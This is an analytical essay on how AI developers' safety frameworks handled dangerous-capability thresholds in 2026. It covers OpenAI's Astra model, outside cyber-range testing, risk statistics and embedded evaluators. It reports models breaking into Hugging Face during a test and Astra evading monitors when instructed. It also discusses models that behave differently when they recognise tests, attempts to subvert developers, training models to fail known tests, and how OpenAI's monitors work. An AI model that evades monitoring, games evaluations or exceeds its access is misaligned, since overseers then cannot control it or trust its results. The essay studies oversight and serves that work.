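The declaration is a test of the incentive problem. Anthropic made it nine days before a share sale that raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), which is a bad time to announce a dangerous capability. The declaration fits Karnofsky's argument that companies will be more candid when candour does them less harm. Under version 3.4, meeting this threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic checks of how its models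 behave, better internal searches for jailbreaks, and reports on all of these, but it does not commit the company to stop. Anthropic had finished one item before the declaration. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by 6 October it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the results of its public reward programmes.

Other explanations are possible, however. METR had published its findings five days earlier, so silence would have been awkward, and companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose important risks. Investors also may not have seen the news as bad. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as presenting self-improving AI as the core of the business plan. A company that plans to reach a threshold has less reason to hide that it has done so, and may have a reason to announce it early.

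Meeting the threshold should also trigger outside review. A Risk Report needs at least one independent review if it covers a "highly capable" model, defined in the policy as one that crosses the automated-research threshold, and if the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. A company that dislikes scrutiny therefore still has some reason not to declare the threshold met. The November declaration exposed a flaw in this rule too. Anthropic had decided that its rate of progress met the threshold but had not named a model that did, so it could argue that no highly capable model yet existed. However, Anthropic's plan for this threshold, elsewhere in the policy, includes external review of its Risk Reports without tying that review to a particular model. Anthropic had also already brought in METR as a reviewer voluntarily.

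On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing down. In it Amodei, the company's chief executive, described its new measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he proposes. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. The company's leaders thus decided to pause releases nine months after it removed the promise to pause, and they can reverse that decision in the same way.

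## OpenAI's Astra model and the Critical cybersecurity threshold

In February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, OpenAI's policy still called for halting development at its highest capability level. Six months later, OpenAI suspected that a new model, Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It slowed some of the work, confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

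### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force when the company tested Astra, tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is rated High if its abilities would significantly increase existing dangers, and Critical if they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm with no ready precedent.

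In cybersecurity, a High model removes obstacles that currently limit the scale of attacks. It might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model meets at least one of two conditions:

- With the help of tools, it can develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", and no human needs to intervene.
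- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person supplies only a general goal.

A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A hardened system is one that its makers or owners have strengthened against attack.

| Stage | High in cybersecurity | Critical in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for this level; safeguards must then sufficiently reduce the risk |
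| Large-scale internal use | Safeguards against misalignment | Extra safeguards, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| Public release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | The same test, applied to the greater danger |

The framework gives many examples of safeguards for High models and none for Critical ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had any, but Astra reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold before that update.

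OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself. Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, weighs the scores with other evidence, recommends a rating and assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group, but the board can reverse it.

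### Disputes before Astra

Critics had already accused OpenAI of misapplying the framework. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model rated High in cybersecurity, and safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not put in place the required safeguards against misalignment. The company replied that these safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently over long periods (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). The framework can be read either way, because it mentions this kind of autonomy when describing the risk but not when listing the safeguards.

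The argument turned to the Critical threshold in July, after OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought at least one of the models seemed to meet the Critical definition, and asked whether OpenAI would have Critical-level safeguards before it continued. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but said the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute because it might require a model to show that it could take control of a computer's operating system at the deepest level. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold, but promised a technical report after its review.

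"Many" systems is just as vague, because the framework gives no number. A company that wants to avoid the rating can always require one more system or a more serious flaw before applying it.

### From suspicion to release

OpenAI did the opposite with Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has Critical cyber abilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection of the model's weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

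SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra might meet. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) quoted Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". OpenAI had applied the lower threshold similarly when it began planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

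On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. It disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff did smaller-scale training and tests. A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI also said it would extend the framework because the existing one was too narrow for the models it expected to build.

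The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so, and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after first raising the possibility of a Critical rating.

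### The evidence for the rating

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's code engine into working attacks. Astra may have seen some of these flaws in its training data, which makes the score weaker evidence of its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

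OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. Astra took up to 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system, the kind of deep access Johnson thought the definition might require.

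The security company Irregular also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's own. The two teams may have used different targets or time limits, or meant different things by "hardened", which the framework does not define. Also, only two products were attacked in depth, while the definition requires "many". A strict reader could have concluded from this evidence that Astra was close to the threshold but had not reached it. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, and the UK's AI Security Institute later found that its own tests supported the rating.

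OpenAI based Astra's cyber rating on an overall judgement of several benchmarks and expert tests. For Critical abilities in biology, by contrast, it had set provisional pass marks with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short of them, although OpenAI conceded that such marks were difficult to set. Relying on an overall judgement makes the cyber rating harder for an outsider to reproduce, but a single pass mark on ExploitBench would have been easy to meet partly from memory.

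### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI's new monitoring system begins with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

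OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation used to run the monitored models, although the amount varies widely between tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* misreads this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. If the monitored models use 100 units of computation, the monitors use another 20, which is a sixth of the combined total, and a cluster also does work that isn't monitored this way. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers.

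OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 23 years of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The safeguards also sometimes interrupt users' legitimate work, including long tasks that have little to do with security and work by security professionals trying to fix flaws.

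OpenAI had enough evidence on 7 August to suspect that Astra was dangerous, but it needed until 1 September to confirm this. A trigger that required proof might have saved the time and computing that a false alarm would waste. But staff were running the model inside the company's own systems during those weeks, and a missed danger might have led to another break-in.

### What the trigger changed

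The possibility of a Critical rating changed how OpenAI handled Astra. The company paused work that did not meet the new security rules, and it extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use on the day it announced its suspicion. It is less clear how much this possibility slowed training. On 18 August OpenAI cited Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to slow down, but in *Path to Astra* it linked the two-week pause to the incident. It might have paused then even without a capability threshold.

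The trigger also affected who could use Astra's most dangerous abilities. At first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to verified defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. In tests reported in the system card, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a demonstration attack under the ordinary rules and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI makes the model refuse more than usual for accounts that seem risky.

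These limits reduce exposure without changing what the model can do. They also make the release decision depend on how well OpenAI identifies its users. OpenAI lists stolen accounts among the dangers and requires people with Daybreak Blue access to turn on stronger account security.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's argument, made a few days earlier, that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The contrast is weak evidence that a capability trigger restrains a company more than a risk report does, because the two companies had different models and had suffered different incidents.

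### How much risk remained at release

A Critical rating measures what a model can do without safeguards. To release Astra, OpenAI also had to judge that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework requires an internal report assessing the residual risk, but it doesn't state how low that risk must be. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that for misuse it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

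OpenAI's public case rested on several layers of protection. On its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement, since OpenAI designed its standard jailbreak prompts to beat earlier models. Separate classifiers can also block dangerous answers that the model would otherwise give. Four private companies tested the combined safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. However, OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that helped with developing attacks. OpenAI then addressed these jailbreaks.

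OpenAI added a version of its internal monitoring to the public product to guard against harmful actions that no user has asked for. The monitoring can miss such actions or detect them only after the harm is done, and it cannot automatically pause some requests that customers send through their own software. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to.

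These results describe how individual safeguards perform, not how likely someone is to use Astra to cause severe harm, for instance by disrupting power stations or breaking into international financial systems. That likelihood also depends on the number and skill of the attackers. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the release statement quantifies the remaining risk.

In its two September statements, OpenAI did at least defend the release by citing Astra's own protections rather than by comparing Astra with competitors' models. Its framework allows such comparisons. The Safety Advisory Group may consider what other companies' models already make possible, and OpenAI may reduce its safeguards, on certain conditions, if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones.

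### The case for stopping

The critics' strongest evidence is the framework's instruction to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified the necessary standards. In July, Calvin and Johnson applied this instruction to the models in the Hugging Face incident. Their argument also counts against releasing Astra, because if a model is too dangerous to develop without Critical-level safeguards, offering it to the public without them would be worse. Yet OpenAI kept some Astra work going throughout August, restarted its largest run before announcing the rating, and released the model two days after the announcement.

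OpenAI says that a Critical rating calls for stronger safeguards during development and before release, and that it had put them in place. The framework partly supports this. It calls for a halt only until OpenAI has specified the standards, and it does not forbid the release of a Critical model with sufficient safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI had only a suspicion, and for models that the company forecasts will become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards but does not explicitly require a halt.

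The critics have a better case about the order of events. OpenAI defined the Critical threshold early but did not write its safeguard requirements until it had a Critical model waiting for release, so it had to decide what was acceptable with a finished product to sell. *Path to Astra* describes two dangers that the safeguards must cover, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and the measures OpenAI had taken against them. It does not set out a separate standard that an outsider could compare with those measures.

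Opinions also differed on whether the delay was long enough. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered the slowdown a positive sign and argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that took. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom called the slowdown a legitimate effort. He told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

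### Rewriting the framework

According to Axios, most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical. Its age only partly explains the problem, since OpenAI had substantially revised it in April 2025. A deeper problem was that its main checks came before release, while the summer's trouble began inside the company. The framework did allow OpenAI to assess a model during development if forecasts suggested a severe risk, but this depended on accurate forecasts. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

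Using a capability threshold to trigger safeguards during development is partly circular, because a sufficiently capable model can do harm during the test meant to reveal its abilities, much as an altered virus is dangerous before anyone has measured it. One solution is to apply strong containment to every advanced model from the start.

OpenAI appears to be moving in this direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises safeguards by stage: research, use inside the company, and public release. A Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), summarises the rules for research. Models train without an internet connection, and monitoring stops the job automatically if a model gets online. Staff can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next,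 and has introduced safety cases.

Under this arrangement, basic containment no longer depends on recognising a dangerous ability in time, but someone must still judge that the remaining risk is acceptable before release. A safety case makes that judgement easier to examine only if outsiders can read it.

The other gap was misalignment. The framework's three tracked categories all concern ability, and a model's propensities matter mainly when OpenAI chooses and assesses safeguards. In August, chief executive Sam Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A few weeks after releasing Astra, it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment tests. If both models were rated Critical, the cyber threshold alone could not have distinguished between them.

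OpenAI still supports capability triggers. It is asking Congress for mandatory "capability-based" safety regulation, and its own thresholds still affect its legal obligations. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it complies with laws in California and the EU and applies parts of the older document. OpenAI has also begun letting outsiders examine more of its evidence. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes a pilot in which METR and three other organisations evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

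## What outside testers can check

OpenAI itself judged GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published outside evidence on that judgment in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The institute reported that both models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed.

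### The Zero Energy test

The simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a network without the kind of weak route that the institute had planted for models to find in earlier tests. The models received a goal but no advice on how to reach it.

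| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated equipment fault. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

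In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier test called The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network. The network was small and weakly defended, and the AI Security Institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish the attack. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The institute considers Zero Energy significantly harder but cannot quantify the difference, so the two results show rapid progress but cannot be used to calculate its rate.

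The Astra models had some help that a real attacker might not get. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and no security staff were watching the network. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that one of Windows' own protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and that the software lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach more internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would. The institute will test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). On the other hand, the network had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, which give intruders more ways in.

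The institute concluded that its results support the Critical rating. It pointed in particular to OpenAI's condition about devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Even if every figure is accurate, whether the target was "hardened" could still be disputed because of the router fault and the missing protection. The institute also did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

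### How much a repeated test can establish

Outside testers can repeat a capability test because its setup can be written down: the model version, its tools, the target, and the limits on time and text. Runs are also fairly cheap. At the median cost per attempt, 100 more attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $17,000.

Another team can also test the same question independently. The security company Irregular ran a separate set of complete attacks in addition to the challenges on which GPT-6 Astra easily beat GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate on these attacks of 27 percent for Sol and 59 percent for Astra. Irregular and the institute therefore agree that Astra is far ahead of Sol, although both had to rely on OpenAI to give them the right model.

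Luck affects any count of successes. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, the usual 95 percent range for its true success rate is

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100)

or roughly 50 to 70 percent. This approximation works badly for small samples and for scores near zero or 100 percent, so the ranges below come from an exact method.

| Result | 95% range for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
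| 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74–100% |
| 60 of 100 | 50–70% |
| 240 of 400 | 55–65% |

Mythos Preview first scored three of ten on The Last Ones and later scored six of ten. The uncertainty ranges for these scores overlap so much that the rise could easily be luck. Halving the width of a range takes four times as many runs.

A rule can allow for uncertainty in test scores. Suppose safeguards must begin once a model's true success rate reaches 50 percent. A cautious regulator would apply them to a model that passed 42 of 100 tasks, because its true rate could still plausibly be 50 percent. A developer who thought this unfair could pay for more runs to narrow the range of plausible rates.

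Repeating the test on the same network does not show whether the test resembles the real world. Twelve passes on one network are strong evidence about that network but much weaker evidence about corporate networks in general. To learn about corporate networks in general, testers would need many different networks, and this one took five months to build.

### Three thousand quiet years

Nobody can use repeated trials to confirm that a model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe. If the yearly probability is p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, one needs a quiet period so long that it would happen only 5 percent of the time if p were exactly 1 in 1,000:

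0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000 years

As a rule of thumb, the number of years needed is three divided by the probability, so checking a limit of one in a million would take three million years.

Industries with many similar machines can build up experience faster. A fleet of 400 reactors accumulates 3,000 reactor-years in seven and a half years. AI developers can't build up experience this way because they replace their models every few months. Running a million copies of one model doesn't count as a million separate trials, since the copies share the same faults.

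Refuting a low risk estimate takes much less time than confirming one. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of a catastrophe in the first decade would be only about 1 percent. A single catastrophe in that time would therefore be strong evidence that the estimate was too low, but that evidence would come too late for safeguards to prevent the harm.

Outsiders can still check parts of the estimate. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a successful attack at 1 in 1,000 by multiplying three chances of 1 in 10: that a capable group tries an attack that year, that it gets past the safeguards, and that the attack then works. If testers fail 29 times in a row, they can be 95 percent confident that the chance of success is below 1 in 10, because a 1 in 10 chance would produce that many straight failures less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Testers can make 29 attempts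 to get past a filter, and they can simulate at least some attacks 29 times. They can't test how likely a terrorist group is to try an attack, so that number has to come from intelligence and historical records.

The multiplication also needs checking, because each probability must assume that the earlier steps succeeded. A group skilled enough to beat the safeguards is probably also better than average at the attack, and 1 in 10 would then be too low for the last step. An outsider can redo the calculation with other assumptions to see which ones determine the result. METR did something similar with Anthropic's figures on automated research, but the pace of progress was too uncertain for the calculation to give a clear answer.

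Forecasts of more frequent events are easier to test. A developer with a good model of misuse should be able to predict how often people will jailbreak its filters or steal vetted users' accounts. If it gives each of 100 such events a 10 percent chance, and the events are independent, about ten should happen, though chance could easily produce anywhere from five to sixteen. If thirty happened within a year, that would discredit the forecasts. Accurate forecasts would be only modest evidence that the developer can predict catastrophes, which may have different causes from everyday misuse.

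Agreement between teams is a further check if the teams are independent. Righetti's estimate of the risk of an epidemic closely matched an expert survey, but he had helped write the survey. Capability testers who disagree can run each other's tests, but risk assessors who disagree about the number of attackers may have no test to run. If the assessors agree, they may just be making the same guess.

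### How a developer can lower a capability score

Testers can get a reassuring score by stopping a test early. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the units in which models read and write text. When the institute estimated in February 2026 how fast models' cyber abilities were growing, it used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That limit may have been sensible for the estimate, which used different and mostly shorter tasks, but on Zero Energy it would almost certainly have turned twelve successes into none. Time limits have the same effect. At least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successful runs took 42.6 hours or more, so a 40-hour limit would have left at most five successes.

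Even with generous limits, the institute's tests don't show the most a model can do. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz says better supporting software, bigger budgets and human guidance could improve them. The institute also accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Refusals can also hide an ability. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra rarely built a demonstration attack under the ordinary rules but usually built one with the access given to vetted defenders. An outsider with an ordinary account would therefore have mostly measured the safeguards. To measure the ability itself, testers need a version without the safeguards, which only the developer can supply unless it has published the weights.

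Test settings also affect the results. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound. It measured everyday safety, such as whether the model produces forbidden content, at the lowest effort, because most people use the model that way. High effort is the right choice for a capability threshold. A company that also tested dangerous capabilities at the lowest effort could describe its method truthfully and still report a lower score.

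Training on a test usually raises the score, which would make a dangerous model look more dangerous. But a developer could also train a model to refuse or fail the tasks in a well-known test, or to pass a well-known test of its safeguards, while similar requests still worked. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. New tests help against memorisation. Zero Energy was new and cut off from the internet, so the Astra models could not have remembered or looked up a solution. If the institute keeps the network secret, it can reuse it, but fewer people can repeat the result. If it publishes everything, future models may be trained on the answers.

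Outside testers can rerun a measurement, but they have no authority over how the threshold is defined, so a developer that cannot change a score can still change what it means. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for automated research, usually for defensible reasons. OpenAI's terms "many" and "hardened" leave room for argument even if the wording stays the same. Testers can at most state which version of the threshold they tested against.

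### Favourable assumptions in a risk estimate

A developer can adjust a risk estimate in more places, and small adjustments compound. Righetti's model of bioterrorism has six inputs. If a model simply multiplied six inputs, reducing each by 30 percent would cut the estimate to about 12 percent of the original (0.7⁶). None of the six changes would look outrageous, because experts' answers in this field can differ by a factor of 200.

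An outsider may suspect bias in such an estimate but would struggle to prove it. A weak capability test is easier to expose, because another team can run the model for longer and publish a higher score. The developer could partly address the problem with estimates by publishing the result under the least favourable plausible inputs next to its preferred one, so that readers can tell how much the result depends on its choice of inputs. The developer would still decide which inputs count as plausible.

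### The evaluators inside OpenAI

Much of the evidence on safeguards and monitoring stays inside the company. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo adds that risk depends on a company's procedures as well as its models, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use.

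In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman said evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, examines what such arrangements should specify, including their scope and timing, how assessors gather information, and what they may disclose. It recommends starting with how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. GovAI wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns.

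In the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders say that, to be independent, evaluators should control what they write, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also ask companies to embed several organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. OpenAI published its own principles for assessors the same month. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), these include time for a company to fix problems before publication.

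OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, in a planned second assessment, its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
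| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

The access is considerable but narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is purely internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning, records of earlier tests and safety case documents. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. It accepts no payment beyond the cost of computing and facilities. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with six people for four months.

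Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said talking to staff matters because "they tell you what you're missing". If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

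Of the four assessors, Goodfire fits the letter's idea of independence least well. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. He welcomes the programme overall and considers all four good choices.

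### What inside access adds

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Inside access lets assessors test this claim by reviewing work sessions. If they review 3,000 sessions chosen at random and find no attempt, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 session in 1,000 contains an attempt they would recognise.

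That is useful evidence, but it does not give the probability of a catastrophe. If a company ran a million sessions a day, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would allow almost a thousand attempts daily. An assessor would also have to estimate how many of those the company's controls would stop, how many attempts the assessor had failed to recognise, and how much damage the rest could do. For misuse, the number and skill of attackers are as uncertain to an assessor inside the company as to one outside it, and none of the four pilots sets out to estimate them. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning. Embedded assessors can check some inputs to a risk estimate, mainly those about safeguards and model behaviour, and can examine the reasoning in a safety case, but they cannot confirm the final number.

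Readers outside the company also learn less than the assessors do. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, though the full version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, although the summer's trouble began with models under development. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Readers of METR's review of Anthropic's unredacted Risk Report similarly had to trust METR about evidence they could not see.

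Both Apollo and Transluce secured the right to explain how these restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers should at least be able to tell which claims nobody outside the company has checked. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

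## Triggers for misaligned AI

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment can be as minor as cheating on an exercise to get a higher score, or as serious as sabotaging the next model's safety tests. OpenAI's outside assessors are mainly examining how its models behave, which a capability threshold does not measure. Companies have tried to base triggers for misalignment on ability, access, behaviour in tests and real incidents. OpenAI now also wants a written argument for safety before training continues.

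### Why ability is a poor guide

When people misuse a model, the number of attempts depends on how many of them want to do harm. With misalignment, the attempts come from the model. The expected number of successful harmful actions in a year is roughly

A = S × t × P

where S is the number of work sessions in which the model has enough access to do serious damage, t the share of those sessions in which it tries, and P the chance that an attempt succeeds. A capability test mostly measures P. The developer largely controls S, and t is the model's propensity.

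In a hypothetical example, a company runs two models for ten million sessions each. The more capable model tries something harmful once in ten million sessions and succeeds half the time, so the company should expect 0.5 successes a year. The weaker model tries once in 100,000 sessions and succeeds 5 percent of the time, so the company should expect five. A capability threshold set between the two would put the extra safeguards on the more capable model, even though it is expected to succeed at fewer harmful acts.

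Capability still matters for the least capable models. If a model cannot plan over many steps or hide what it is doing, P is close to zero and the model's propensity hardly matters. Developers relied on this argument for years, but it weakens with each generation of models.

Timing is another difficulty, because most misuse thresholds apply before release. That is reasonable when outsiders get access only at release, but a model in training already runs on the company's computers, and staff may have it write code and manage experiments long before then. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) noted that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. Company rules only partly cover this period. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released, and to internal use only "in some cases",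 for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

### Models that recognise a test

A developer could try to measure directly how often a model misbehaves by giving it chances to do so in tests. This works only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. If it misbehaves at a rate m when it does not recognise a test, recognises a fraction r of tests, and never misbehaves in the tests it recognises, the measured rate will be m × (1 − r). A model that misbehaves in 2 percent of real sessions and recognises nine tests in ten would misbehave in only 0.2 percent of tests.

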